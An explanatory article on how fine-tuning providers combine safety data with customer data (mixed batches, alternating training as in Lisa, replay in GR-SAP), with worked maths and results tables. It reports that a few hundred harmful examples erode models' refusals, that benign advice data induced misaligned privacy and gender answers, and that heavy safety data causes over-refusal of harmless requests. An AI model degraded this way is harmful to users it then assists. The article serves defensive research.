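# Combining safety and task losses when fine-tuning language models: mixed batches, alternating training and gradient projection

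## The two losses in a customer fine-tuning job

Fine-tuning means training an already trained language model further on a smaller, more specialised set of examples. A bank might fine-tune a general model on its past support conversations, or a publisher on articles that its editors have sorted by topic. Companies that keep their models' weights (the numbers that training adjusts) private sell fine-tuning as a service. The customer uploads a file of prompts with the desired answers, and the provider trains the model on them and runs it for the customer through a programming interface. The customer's data therefore changes the weights, though the customer has no direct access to them.

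Those changes can weaken a model's refusals of harmful requests, which its maker trained into it before putting it on sale. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (2023), Qi, Zeng and colleagues found that OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama 2 chat model both answered more harmful requests after fine-tuning, even on ordinary, harmless instruction datasets. Stanford HAI's policy brief *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-tuning* (2024) called customisation features "fundamentally at odds" with the guardrails in the base models.

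To counter this, the provider, who answers for what the hosted model writes, can add its own safety data to the customer's training job. This data pairs requests, usually harmful ones, with safe answers, usually refusals. The set can be small. Yi, Li and colleagues (2025) used 100 safety examples in *SafeGrad*, a paper on removing the harmful part of the customer's training signal, while Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024) used 10,000 in *Lisa*, a paper on alternating between the two kinds of data. The provider now has two losses to reduce at once, and researchers have proposed several ways to combine them: mixing the data, alternating between the two sets, editing the customer's updates where they work against safety, or capping the safety loss.

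### What the providers disclose

Of OpenAI, Google and Amazon, only Amazon describes safety data inside a customer's training run.

OpenAI describes checks before and after training. According to its *Reinforcement fine-tuning*, a guide to training a model against a scoring program, a training file must pass an automated safety screening before the job can use it. *Supervised fine-tuning*, which covers training on example answers, describes a test of the finished model in 13 categories, including hate, instructions for self-harm and advice on illicit acts. OpenAI blocks deployment if the model falls below the pass threshold in any category. The customer then learns which categories fell short, and OpenAI suggests its published rules for model behaviour as a place to look for additional training data. The customer is thus the one who adds safety data after a failed test, and the guide does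 not mention OpenAI adding any of its own.

The service is also closing. OpenAI stopped taking new fine-tuning customers on May 7, 2026, according to its *Deprecations*, and remaining customers will not be able to start jobs from January 6, 2027. Customers' existing tuned models will keep running until OpenAI retires their base models.

Google discloses nothing about safety data in customer fine-tuning jobs. According to Google Cloud's overview of Gemini tuning, a supervised job learns additional parameters, which the service combines with the original model. Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* lists settings the customer can choose, including the number of passes over the data, the adapter size and a learning-rate multiplier. Google also offers filters on Gemini's output, which Google Cloud's *Safety and content filters* describes as a barrier that does not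 directly influence the model's behaviour. These filters can stop a harmful answer from reaching the user, but they do not prevent the model from learning to write one.

Amazon's cloud division, AWS, lets customers mix their data with some of the data Amazon used to fine-tune its own Nova models. AWS's *Supervised Fine-Tuning* lists the available categories, including "rai" (responsible AI), which holds safety material. In the sample configurations for text, half the mix comes from the customer and half from Amazon. The safety category makes up 1 per cent of Amazon's half for Nova 1.0 and 1.5 per cent for Nova 2.0, or 0.5 and 0.75 per cent of the whole mix. A sample for images and video with Nova 2.0 has no safety category. The customer sets these proportions. AWS recommends not mixing for customers who start from the finished model and care only about the task, and the sample code in AWS's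 *Nova Data Mixing* adds only programming and mathematics data. Amazon's main stated reason for mixing is to preserve the model's general abilities.

AWS also refers to "a robust adaptation method" that minimises changes to the model's built-in protections. This method could be related to one of the schemes in the research literature, but AWS does not describe the algorithm, so outsiders cannot tell. AWS leaves end-to-end testing to the customer.

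Because the companies have published so little, the measurements come from academic experiments on open models. Huang et al. and Yi et al. used models with between 2.7 and 8 billion parameters, which are probably much smaller than most of the models the companies sell.

### Losses, gradients and adapters

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and at each step it gives every possible next token a probability. Cross-entropy loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the right token, averaged over the tokens of the desired answer. The loss on a token is about 0.11 if the model gave it a probability of 0.9, and about 2.30 if the probability was 0.1. The desired answer is usually a refusal in the safety data and whatever the customer wants in the customer data, perhaps a single word such as "positive".

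The gradient of a loss is a list of slopes, one for each weight, giving the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight rose. Training moves the weights a small step against the gradient, over and over. If w stands for the weights, h for the task loss, ∇h for its gradient and η for the step size, one step on the customer's data is

w ← w − η∇h(w)

That step also changes the safety loss, f. For a small step the new safety loss is approximately

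f(w) − η(∇f · ∇h)

The dot stands for the inner product, which is found by multiplying the matching entries of the two lists and adding the results. A positive inner product means the step on the customer's data lowers the safety loss too. A negative one means the step raises it, which researchers call gradient conflict. For example, in a toy model with two weights, a task gradient of (2, −1) and a safety gradient of (−1, 1) have an inner product of −2 − 1 = −3, so a task step of size 0.01 raises the safety loss by about 0.03.

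The inner product of two gradients depends on their lengths as well as their directions. The cosine removes the effect of length by dividing the inner product by the lengths of both gradients. It ranges from −1 for opposite directions, through 0 for perpendicular ones, to 1 for the same direction. In the toy model it is about −0.95, so the two gradients point in nearly opposite directions.

Most of the experiments use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes each original weight matrix, trains two thin matrices, and adds their product to the original. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a rank-8 adapter (the rank used in both *Lisa* and *SafeGrad*) has 65,536 trainable numbers instead of about 16.8 million. AWS offers LoRA alongside full training, and Google's "adapter size" plays a similar role to the rank.

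Some schemes replace cross-entropy on the safety data with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the model being tuned and a reference model, which is a frozen copy of the safety-trained model from before the customer's job begins. For each possible next token, the KL divergence multiplies the reference model's probability by the logarithm of the ratio between the reference model's probability and the tuned model's, and sums the results. It is zero when the two models agree exactly. If the reference model splits its probability 0.9 to 0.1 between starting a refusal and starting to comply, and the tuned model splits it evenly, the divergence is about 0.37. Unlike cross-entropy, which scores only the token in the written answer, the KL divergence takes into account the probability of every alternative.

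### Two objectives and one set of weights

Huang and colleagues write the provider's problem as a search for the weights w that minimise

f(w) + h(w)

where f is the safety loss and h the task loss. Yi and colleagues keep the two losses apart, as a pair to minimise together, and look for a Pareto optimal solution. A model is Pareto optimal if no other available model has a lower value of one loss without a higher value of the other. Suppose a provider could choose between a model with a safety loss of 0.1 and a task loss of 0.6, and a second with 0.3 and 0.4. Neither is better on both counts, so moving from one to the other is a Pareto trade-off. A third model with 0.4 and 0.6 is worse than the second on both and drops out. Mathematics can discard the third, but the choice between the first two depends on how much task performance the provider will give up for a given amount of safety. A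 common shortcut is to put a weight on one of the losses and minimise the sum.

The severity of the trade-off depends on what the customer has uploaded. A model can learn to label film reviews and still refuse to explain how to steal a car, because the two lessons concern different prompts. But if the customer's file contains the car question with a helpful answer, the model cannot satisfy both data sets. In that case, h averages over the harmful examples as well as the legitimate ones, so the provider does not want h to be as low as possible. It wants the model to learn the legitimate examples and continue to do badly on the harmful ones, but nobody has labelled which are which.

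### Test materials and measures

Researchers simulate this situation by building the customer's file themselves. The harmful examples usually come from BeaverTails, a collection of safety-labelled questions and answers that Ji and colleagues published in 2023. Researchers use its safe answers as the provider's safety data, mix its unsafe answers into the customer data, and test the finished model on its held-out prompts. Using one source for all three is convenient, but it probably makes the schemes look more effective than they would be in practice, since a real customer's harmful examples may not resemble anything in the provider's safety set.

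Three datasets are common choices for the legitimate task. SST-2 consists of sentences from film reviews, which the model labels positive or negative. AG News consists of news items, which the model classifies by topic. GSM8K consists of school-level arithmetic word problems that take several steps to solve, and the experimenters grade the final number. Task accuracy is the percentage of correct answers on held-out examples. Both papers use 872 examples for SST-2 and 1,000 for each of the other two.

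The harmful ratio is the share of customer examples that are harmful. The harmful score is the percentage of answers to harmful test prompts that a classifier flags as unsafe, so lower is better. Both papers use 1,000 such prompts, but Huang and colleagues use a moderation model from the BeaverTails project as the classifier, while Yi and colleagues use Llama Guard 3. This is one of several differences that make scores hard to compare across papers.

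A model can get a low harmful score without being good at refusing harmful requests. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned two versions of Llama 2 on clean SST-2 data, one with prior safety training and one without. The version without it had a harmful score of 24.1, ten points lower than the other, probably because a raw model fine-tuned on one-word labels writes little that a classifier could flag.

### How little harmful data it takes

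For their main measurement, Huang and colleagues did their own safety training on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 base model. They then fine-tuned it, with no defence, for 20 passes over 5,000 examples, which were SST-2 sentences mixed with a varying share of harmful material.

| Harmful ratio | Harmful score (%) | Task accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 33.9 | near zero |
| 0% | 34.6 | 95.30 |
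| 5% | 49.1 | 95.30 |
| 10% | 51.6 | 94.95 |
| 20% | 52.5 | 95.76 |
| 30% | 53.6 | 95.30 |

At a harmful ratio of 5 per cent (250 examples), the harmful score is 15.2 points higher than the aligned starting model's. Task accuracy matches the clean run to two decimal places, so a provider who tracked only the customer's metric would conclude that the job had succeeded.

Most of the damage came from those first 250 examples. Raising the harmful share from 5 to 30 per cent added another 4.5 points, and a file containing only harmful examples scored 52.6, no worse than the mixed files. The loss on the safety data kept rising with the harmful share, which Huang and colleagues interpret as the model forgetting its safety training.

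Newer models are no more resistant to harmful examples. Yi and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 3, a 4-billion-parameter model that Google had already trained to follow instructions, on only 1,000 examples. The harmful score was 34.9 when 50 of the examples were harmful and 51.0 when 100 were. Task accuracy fell slightly, from 94.38 to 94.15.

In the clean row of the table, ordinary SST-2 training moved the harmful score by 0.7 points, less than the sampling error of about 1.5 points for 1,000 prompts. This seems to conflict with the 2023 finding about harmless data, but both results can be right. One-word sentiment labels are very different from the general instruction data that Qi and colleagues used, and a model that already gives unsafe answers to a third of the test prompts has less safety to lose than a commercial chat model. The size of the effect evidently varies with the task and the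 starting model, so a provider has to measure it in its own case.

Screening the file first helps, but some harmful examples still get through. The moderation model that Huang and colleagues tried as a filter classified 7.71 per cent of harmful examples as harmless. In separate runs with 20 per cent harmful examples, filtering before ordinary fine-tuning gave a harmful score of 38.8, against 46.3 without the filter. The filter and the scoring classifier came from the same project, so a filter might do worse on unfamiliar kinds of harm.

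### The retention share

Raw harmful scores depend heavily on the starting model, which makes it hard to say how much a defence has achieved. The retention share puts the result on a common scale, as the part of the added harm that a scheme prevents:

retention share = (undefended score − scheme's score) / (undefended score − aligned starting score)

In the 5 per cent row above, the undefended score is 49.1 and the aligned starting score is 33.9, so fine-tuning added 15.2 points. A scheme that finished at 41.5 would have prevented 7.6 of those points, so its retention share would be 50 per cent. A scheme that finished at 33.9 would have a share of 100 per cent, though its model would still give unsafe answers to about a third of harmful prompts. The share is negative if a scheme does worse than no defence, and above 100 per cent if it leaves the model safer than it was before fine-tuning.

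The formula is unreliable when fine-tuning has done little harm. In the clean SST-2 run the denominator is only 0.7 points. A scheme that scored 33.9 would have a retention share of 100 per cent and one that scored 35.3 would have a share of minus 100 per cent, although the two differ by only 14 answers in a thousand.

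## Mixing safety examples into the training batches

The simplest way to train on both datasets is to put them in one file, shuffle it and fine-tune as usual. Training works through the file in batches, small groups of examples whose losses the program averages before each change to the weights. Most batches then contain customer examples with an occasional refusal among them. The provider can also compute the two losses separately and minimise a weighted sum,

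h(w) + ρf(w)

where h is the task loss, f is the safety loss and ρ (the Greek letter rho) is a fixed number that sets how much the safety loss counts. Either way, the job needs no second copy of the model and no change to the optimiser. It costs only the time for the extra examples, about 10 per cent if there is one safety example for every ten from the customer.

### How the data ratio sets the weight

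Shuffling fixes a weight too, whether or not the provider has thought about one. With N customer examples and M safety examples, the average loss over the combined file is

(N·h + M·f) / (N + M)

which is smallest at the same w as h + (M/N)f. So ρ equals M/N, and 1,000 customer examples with 100 safety examples give ρ = 0.1. If r is the safety share of the combined file, the same weight is r/(1 − r).

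A weight of ρ = 0.1 does little when the task and safety gradients conflict strongly. In the earlier toy model, a task step of size 0.01 raised the safety loss by 0.03. Adding a tenth of the safety gradient reduces the rise to 0.028, and preventing it would take ρ = 1.5. A small weight works better in real runs than this example suggests, because the gradients change as the model moves. The aligned starting model already refuses most harmful requests, so its safety loss is near a minimum and the safety gradient is small. That gradient grows as training on the customer's data moves the model away from the minimum, until the weighted safety gradient cancels the task gradient at ∇h = −ρ∇f. With a smaller ρ, the model drifts further before reaching that point.

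A provider who wants to give safety more weight can repeat the safety examples or multiply their loss. Repeating each of the 100 examples ten times gives ρ = 1 but nearly doubles the length of the job. Multiplying their loss by ten adds no computation, but it makes each step depend heavily on whether its batch contains a refusal.

### Batches with no safety examples

Random shuffling leaves many batches with no safety examples. The 1,100 examples make 110 batches of 10, with an average of 0.91 safety examples per batch. The chance that a batch has none is about (10/11)^10, or 39 per cent, so about 42 of the 110 steps train on customer data alone. Another 39 per cent of batches contain exactly one safety example, and the rest contain two or more. At a safety share of 0.5 per cent, as in AWS's sample mix for Nova 1.0, about 95 per cent of batches of 10 would have none.

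A fixed quota puts the same number of safety examples in every batch. If each batch holds nine customer examples and one refusal, a pass over the customer's data takes about 111 steps and uses most safety examples once and a few twice. The average weight barely changes, from 0.10 to 0.11. The quota helps more at a high learning rate. At a low one, gaps between refusals matter little because many small steps end up in roughly the same place in any order. Optimisers such as AdamW also reduce the effect of gaps, since with the usual settings each step follows a running average of roughly the last ten gradients. The more dependable benefit is that every batch has a safety loss to measure, so the program can average the losses on the two kinds of example separately and apply the provider's chosen ρ.

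### Long answers and short refusals

Separate averages matter because the proportion of safety examples in a file can be a poor guide to their weight in the loss. Many training programs average the loss over all the answer tokens in a batch, so a long answer counts for more than a short one. Suppose the file's 1,000 customer answers are 200 tokens each and its 100 refusals are 20 tokens each. Safety examples then make up 9 per cent of the file, but their 2,000 tokens get only about 1 per cent of the weight in the loss, because the customer answers have 200,000.

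For a customer who wants one-token labels, the same 100 refusals outweigh the task. They contribute 2,000 tokens against the customer's 1,000, so safety gets two-thirds of the weight in the loss. A provider that used the same data ratio for both customers would therefore weight safety very differently for each. Averaging the loss within each example first, and then across examples, restores the weight that the ratio implies.

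### Trade-offs that no weight can reach

Some sensible compromises can't be selected with any value of ρ. In the earlier pair of models, the first had a safety loss of 0.1 and a task loss of 0.6, and the second had 0.3 and 0.4. A third model with a safety loss of 0.22 and a task loss of 0.52 is also Pareto optimal. At ρ = 1, the first two each have a weighted sum of 0.70, and the third has 0.74. Any smaller ρ favours the second model and any larger ρ favours the first, so no ρ selects the third.

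On a plot of one loss against the other, the Pareto optimal models form a curve called the Pareto front. Minimising a weighted sum amounts to sliding a straight line, with a slope set by ρ, up from the origin until it touches the front. Where the front bulges away from the origin, the line can touch only the ends of the bulge, so no value of ρ selects a model between them. A small change in ρ can move the result from one end to the other. Limiting the safety loss to 0.25 would instead select the third model.

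Neural network losses are not convex functions of the weights, so such bulges are possible, but the mathematics does not show how common they are in real fine-tuning jobs. Training also usually stops before reaching the exact minimum, and may end at a compromise that is not the minimum for any fixed ρ. Finding a good ρ takes several runs, and whether a tuned ρ can match gradient projection has to be tested by experiment.

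### The first experiments

Researchers first mixed in safety examples when fine-tuning models that had little safety training to lose. *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues, 2023) added between 100 and 2,000 safety examples to 20,000 general instructions from the Alpaca dataset. The safety examples came from questions that people had written to provoke harmful answers. GPT-3.5 Turbo rewrote the questions as instructions and supplied safe replies. The researchers then trained Meta's first LLaMA models and the similar Falcon 7B with LoRA for four passes through the data. In a manual check, the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA trained without safety data gave unsafe responses to 44 of 50 malicious instructions. Harmfulness began to fall with the first 100 safety examples and fell substantially with 500 to 1,000. Accuracy on the yes-or-no questions in BoolQ was 77.16 per cent without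 safety data and 77.09 per cent with 2,000 safety examples.

The batches held 128 examples, so in the run with 100 safety examples, about 53 per cent of batches would have had none. Harmfulness still fell, which suggests that a quota of safety examples in each batch is not essential. However, the experiment used base models that were learning to refuse for the first time, so it shows that mixing can add safety behaviour but does not test whether mixing can preserve it.

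Zong, Bohdal and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost*, studied a problem closer to the provider's. They tested models that answer questions about images, which developers build by fine-tuning a language model that usually has some safety training already. One test added to each harmful request an instruction to begin the answer with agreement. The Vicuna 7B language model failed to refuse 69.4 per cent of these requests, and LLaVA, the image model built from it, failed to refuse 78.3 per cent. Removing the training examples that a classifier flagged as harmful lowered LLaVA's rate only to 73.3 per cent.

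Mixing safety examples into the training data worked far better. The team's VLGuard dataset has about 3,000 instructions with answers, based on about 2,000 images. Some answers are refusals and others give ordinary help. When mixed into LLaVA's training data, where it made up 0.3 per cent of the total, it cut the failure rate to 10.6 per cent, well below that of the original language model. On harmful requests about harmless pictures, the rate fell from 87.5 to 0.9 per cent. A separate round of safety training after the main fine-tuning, with 5,000 ordinary examples added to the safety set, did about as well. Zong and colleagues counted any answer without a standard refusal phrase as a failure, and the picture requests came from the same collection as the training data, so the near-zero figures probably overstate the model's safety.

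Safety examples can be enough at 0.3 per cent of the training data when most of the other data concern unrelated subjects. Mixing works less well when a customer's file contains many harmful examples. In one set of runs, the harmful score rose from 3.1 to 37.5 as the proportion of harmful examples grew. Huang and colleagues also compared VLGuard's method with alternating training.

Both early papers found that safety examples worked less well on prompts of a different kind. Bianchi and colleagues found that when the test prompts were instructions, safety examples phrased as questions, such as how to break into a house, were less effective than the same requests phrased as instructions. When Zong's team replaced VLGuard with the text-only safety data from *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, LLaVA refused most harmful text prompts but still answered 85.1 per cent of the harmful requests about pictures.

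### Replaying the model's own answers

A provider that trained its own model can reuse the original safety data, but most makers of open models do not publish theirs. Fang, Zhou and Chen (2026), in *GR-SAP*, have the model write a substitute. They tell it that it once refused a request on some sensitive subject, ask it to repeat the request, and start its reply for it. The model then writes a plausible harmful request. They repeat this 512 times for each of 38 subjects, discard near-duplicates and irrelevant requests, and collect the model's answers to the rest. A safety classifier, WildGuard, identifies the unsafe answers. They give the model each of those requests again, with a note that it is harmful and an instruction to refuse, and replace the unsafe answer with the refusal. The whole process takes about 13 minutes on one H100 GPU.

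The case for replay rests on the KL divergence. When the safety answers are samples from the starting model, the cross-entropy loss on them equals, on average,

entropy of the starting model + KL(starting model ‖ tuned model)

The entropy term does not depend on the tuned weights, so reducing the loss means reducing the divergence from the starting model. In the earlier example, where a 0.9 to 0.1 split became an even one, the cross-entropy is 0.69 and the entropy is 0.33, so the divergence is 0.37 (before rounding). Replaying the starting model's own answers therefore gives a gradient that averages zero until the model starts to drift, whereas refusals from another source move the model towards that source's wording and judgement from the first step.

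Fang and colleagues add two theorems. The first splits the divergence between the original safety data and the replayed data into a mismatch in the requests and a mismatch in the answers. They expect the answer mismatch to be small because safety training reduces it. The second theorem bounds the loss of safety by a term proportional to 1/ρ plus terms for these mismatches, so a larger weight ρ should preserve more safety if the replayed data closely match the original data.

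They tested the method on four chat models and five tasks, including school arithmetic and medical questions. Safety data made up 10 per cent of each file and replaced customer examples, so the fine-tuning jobs were no longer than before. The table gives average harmful scores over the five tasks and four sets of test prompts. Aegis is a public safety dataset like BeaverTails, and they kept only the answers in both that were not labelled unsafe.

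| Model | Aligned starting model | No safety data | BeaverTails | Aegis | GR-SAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 | 0.60 | 0.95 | 14.01 | 2.53 | 0.50 |
| Llama 3 | 3.73 | 6.28 | 31.60 | 3.62 | 0.58 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 12.39 | 16.41 | 42.21 | 11.78 | 10.70 |
| Mistral | 37.25 | 45.54 | 43.42 | 12.81 | 13.68 |

GR-SAP's retention share is above 100 per cent for all four models, but replay alone does not explain that. Replaying Llama 3's raw answers gave a score of 5.91, a retention share of about 15 per cent. Dropping the unsafe answers gave 4.99, or 51 per cent, and rewriting them as refusals gave 0.58. These results fit the KL argument, because replaying a model's own answers preserves its mistakes along with its refusals. Most of the gain for Llama 3 came from correcting its behaviour. OLMo 2, which made few mistakes to begin with, scored 0.55 with raw answers and 0.50 with corrected ones.

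The bound also does not predict what happened at larger weights. When Llama 3 was trained on arithmetic, raising the safety share from 10 to about 30 per cent increased its harmful score on one set of disguised harmful requests from 0.86 to 8.07. Fang's team suggest that the extra synthetic data add noise. A provider cannot assume that more safety data will make the model safer.

Task accuracy usually fell by less than a point. The exception was Mistral on WinoGrande, a test of what pronouns refer to, where average accuracy fell from 82.4 to 73.1 per cent. The standard deviation over three runs was 8.5 points, so at least one run probably did very badly.

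### The same recipe with different safety data

In the BeaverTails column, adding safety data made three of the four models much less safe. BeaverTails is the usual source of safety data in this literature, so the result needs checking against other work. In *DataRx*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three chat models on seven tasks, adding one randomly chosen safety example for every hundred task examples. Llama 3's average harmful score rose from 20.2 to 59.2 with BeaverTails but fell to 7.5 with Aegis. Qwen 2.5's score rose from 19.1 to 50.1 with BeaverTails and fell to 13.8 with Aegis. Task accuracy changed little with either dataset.

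One likely reason is that some of the safe answers in BeaverTails are harmless replies that go along with a harmful request instead of refusing it, and these may teach a well-trained model to comply. That would also explain why the dataset looks better in experiments that start from a weaker model, since mixing pulls the model towards the standard of the safety data. Choosing the safety examples carefully helps. In *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting*, Pham, Thalanki and colleagues (2025) got a harmfulness score of 1.19 out of 4 with 150 clear refusals spread across kinds of harm, compared with 1.48 with random safety examples and 2.37 with none.

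The results also varied by task. Aegis cut Mistral's harmful score from 77.1 to 15.7 in the WinoGrande jobs, but only from 67.5 to 66.7 in paragraph-translation jobs. Token averaging could explain some of this, because a few dozen refusals make up a much larger share of the loss when the task answers are single letters than when they are paragraphs. Zhang and colleagues did not test that explanation, and it does not fit every case, since BeaverTails did a great deal of damage in code-writing jobs, where answers are also long.

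Results also vary with the learning rate. Without safety data, raising it from 0.00002 to 0.0002 made all three models less safe on most tasks but usually improved task accuracy, so customers have a reason to choose the riskier setting. The mixing results above come from the higher rate, but that cannot fully explain why BeaverTails failed, because Fang's team saw the same failure with a maximum rate of 0.000002.

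Training on too many refusals also makes a model turn down harmless requests. In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, the model trained with 2,000 safety examples refused more than half of 50 harmless test prompts.

### Harm outside the safety set

A clean safety set with a high weight can still miss the behaviour that goes wrong. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, fine-tuned four open models on advice that was sound in its own setting. One set of 1,000 examples contained advice to keep and share research data. Another was about choosing farm animals by sex, and a third described dangerous acts, such as animals leaping from cliffs. They then asked the models about similar choices where the same answer would be wrong, such as whether an app should keep its users' personal data.

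The models carried the advice over to questions about privacy and about gender equality among people. A language model judge rated 0.2–2.4 per cent of the privacy answers as misaligned before fine-tuning and 11.9–31.2 per cent afterwards. For gender equality, the range rose from 0.6–3.4 per cent to 29.2–51.1 per cent. A filter would have removed nothing from the customer's file. A broad test for misalignment would also have detected little, since no model exceeded 2 per cent on one standard set of questions.

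Bakman and colleagues next mixed in general safety data, using 500 to 4,000 examples labelled safe across 19 categories of harm. They also tried the 2,483-example dataset from *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*. Neither reliably reduced the misalignment, though the Qwen models improved somewhat on gender equality. At 4,000 examples, there was four times as much safety data as customer data (ρ = 4 by example count), so too little weight on safety probably doesn't explain the result. A small number of examples from the affected subject worked far better. Fifty examples returned the privacy results to the starting models' level, 25 did the same for gender equality, and between 10 and 50 were enough for physical safety.

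The test questions closely mirrored the training questions, which probably makes the effect larger than it would be in most customer jobs. Rewording the privacy questions reduced the effect but did not eliminate it. The team also found a similar effect after training on 391 examples from Dolly, an existing instruction dataset. In these examples, the model had to pick the best or worst of several options, and training on them made the models more willing to choose between groups of people.

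Bakman's team tested mixing, but the problem should extend to any scheme that measures safety on the same general set. Alternating training would train on the same refusals. Gradient projection would remove only the part of an update that conflicts with the gradient of those refusals, so a change that affects only privacy advice would remain. A fine-tuning job could stay under a limit on safety loss throughout and still produce the misaligned model. A proximal term is a partial exception because it penalises movement in every direction, but it also limits learning on the customer's task. Training on fifty targeted examples takes very little compute, but the provider has to know which subject needs them, and the customer's file may not show this.

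## Alternating between safety training and customer training

A provider can also alternate between the two datasets, training for a block of steps on safety data, then a block on customer data, and then repeating the cycle. Each batch comes from only one dataset, so the provider sets the balance between them by choosing the number of steps in each block.

Huang and colleagues call this scheme bi-state optimization. It has three settings: K₁, the number of safety steps in a block, K₂, the number of customer steps, and T, the number of cycles. In each cycle the program does the following:

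1. Starting from the current weights, it takes K₁ ordinary training steps on batches of safety data.
2. Starting from where the safety block ended, it takes K₂ steps on batches of customer data.

After T cycles, the provider delivers the weights from the end of the last customer block, so the model's last K₂ steps include no safety training.

Each cycle in the experiments lasted 1,000 steps. With a batch size of five, twenty passes over 5,000 customer examples take 20,000 steps, or about twenty cycles. A 900-step block of customer training uses 4,500 of the 5,000 examples.

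### How the split of steps affects safety

On SST-2 data with a harmful ratio of 10 per cent, alternating 500 safety steps with 500 customer steps gave a harmful score of 46.0. Undefended training gave 51.6 and the aligned starting model scored 33.9, so the retention share was only 32 per cent, even though half the training steps used safety data. A provider would want to use fewer safety steps, but with 100 safety steps and 900 customer steps the score rose to 48.4 and the retention share fell to 18 per cent. With 900 safety steps and 100 customer steps, the score was 37.3 and the retention share 81 per cent.

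The rise from 46.0 to 48.4 is close to the sampling error of about 2.2 points for a difference between two such scores. But across seven splits, the score rose every time more steps went to customer data and fewer to safety data, so the overall trend is clear.

To find out why, Huang and colleagues plotted three quantities during training. The safety loss climbed steeply in runs with few safety steps and stayed lowest in the 900/100 run. The length of the combined gradient, ∇f + ∇h, which is zero at a minimum of the joint loss, approached zero in the 900/100 run but was less stable in the others. Drift, the distance the weights move during one block, was also smallest in the 900/100 run. They conjecture that excess drift is the cause, because a long customer block moves the weights to values that fit the customer's data regardless of the safety data.

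The plots fit that explanation but do not establish it. Huang and colleagues describe the problem as one of asymmetric blocks, yet 900/100 is as asymmetric as 100/900 and gave the best result of any split that included customer training. Moving steps from safety to customer data lengthens the customer block, but it also gives safety less weight overall, as a smaller share of safety examples would in a mixed file. Every cycle in these tests had 1,000 steps, so the results cannot separate the two effects. A run with blocks of 10 and 90 steps would have the same weight as 100/900 but blocks a tenth as long.

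Results for mixing suggest that block length matters. On the same data, VLGuard's method of mixing in safety examples scored 43.9, better than the 500/500 split, with only one safety example for every five from the customer. *The Free-Recipe Limit* (2026) compares mixing and blocks more directly, using six pairs of training set-ups with equal amounts of data, either shuffled or in blocks. Shuffling gave better total performance in all six pairs, and 76 per cent of the advantage was on the skill that later training had overwritten.

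On GSM8K arithmetic, however, plain alternation had a slightly lower harmful score than VLGuard's mixing method with all three models that Huang and colleagues tried. Averaging the loss over tokens could explain the difference, because short refusals get little weight beside long worked solutions in a mixed file but all the weight in a safety block.

### Lisa's penalty on drift

*Lisa*, short for "lazy safety alignment", adds a proximal term to each block. This is a penalty on the squared distance between the current weights and the weights saved at the end of the previous block. If c stands for the weights after the last customer block, the next safety block looks for the weights s that minimise

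f(w) + (ρ/2)‖w − c‖²

The customer block then looks for a new c that minimises

h(w) + (ρ/2)‖w − s‖²

The double bars stand for distance, so ‖w − s‖² is the sum of the squared differences between the two sets of weights. Here ρ is the strength of the penalty, which is a different quantity from the weight on the safety loss in mixed-batch training. One step in the customer block becomes

w ← w − η(∇h(w) + ρ(w − s))

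The extra term pulls the weights back toward s. It has no effect at the start of the block and pulls harder as the weights move away from s. The program has to store one more copy of the trainable weights, which is small with LoRA.

The anchor moves after every block, so the model can gradually end up far from its starting point. Huang and colleagues also tried a fixed anchor, EWC (elastic weight consolidation), which penalises distance from the aligned starting model throughout the job and uses no safety data. Average accuracy on SST-2 fell to 18.2 per cent, far below the 50 per cent expected from guessing, so the model must often have failed to produce a valid label. *Forget About It* (2025) examines a similar choice without a penalty. One of its methods periodically averages the working weights with a moving reference, and the other uses a fixed earlier checkpoint.

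### A worked example with one weight

A model with a single weight w shows what the penalty does. Let the safety loss be f = w²/2, which is lowest at w = 0, and let the task loss be h = (w − 1)²/2, which is lowest at w = 1. Their sum is lowest at w = 1/2. Training starts from the aligned model, at w = 0.

Suppose each block runs until it reaches the exact minimum of its penalised loss. In the safety block the slope is w + ρ(w − c), which is zero at

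s = ρc / (1 + ρ)

In the customer block the slope is (w − 1) + ρ(w − s), which is zero at

c = (1 + ρs) / (1 + ρ)

With ρ = 1, each safety block moves the weight halfway to 0 and each customer block moves it halfway to 1. The first safety block leaves it at 0 and the first customer block takes it to 0.5. The next cycle gives 0.25 and 0.625, and the one after that 0.313 and 0.656. The values are approaching 1/3 and 2/3, and the weight will alternate between them for as long as training continues.

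For any ρ, putting one equation into the other gives the points where the cycle settles:

s = ρ / (1 + 2ρ)  and  c = (1 + ρ) / (1 + 2ρ)

The gap between them is 1/(1 + 2ρ). The same substitution shows that each cycle multiplies the remaining error by (ρ/(1 + ρ))². A larger ρ therefore narrows the gap but slows convergence.

| ρ | After safety block | After customer block | Gap | Cycles to remove 99% of the error |
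|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.333 | 0.667 | 0.333 | 4 |
| 10 | 0.476 | 0.524 | 0.048 | 25 |
| 100 | 0.498 | 0.502 | 0.005 | 232 |

Without a penalty, each block undoes the one before it, and the final model is the same as one trained without safety data. With ρ = 100, the cycle would eventually settle almost exactly at the joint optimum, but after twenty cycles the weight has only reached 0.165. A provider who stopped there would have a model that was very safe because it had barely moved from its starting point, but that had learned little of the task.

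The final losses also depend on which block comes last. With ρ = 1, stopping after a customer block gives a safety loss of 0.222 and a task loss of 0.056, and stopping after a safety block swaps the two values. At the joint optimum, w = 1/2, both losses are 0.125. Averaging the weights from the two stopping points gives exactly this optimum, but only because the two losses curve equally. If the safety loss were 2w², the joint optimum would be w = 0.2, but the cycle would settle at w = 0.111 after safety blocks and w = 0.556 after customer blocks, which average to 0.333.

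In practice, each block stops after a fixed number of steps, usually well short of the minimum. Suppose the safety block has 100 steps of size 0.001 and the customer block has 900. Without a penalty, the cycle settles into alternating between 0.85 and 0.94, on either side of 0.9, which minimizes 0.1f + 0.9h. The split of steps sets the weight on each loss, as the ratio of examples does in a mixed file. With ρ = 1 the two points are 0.81 and 0.89, and with ρ = 10 they are 0.58 and 0.62.

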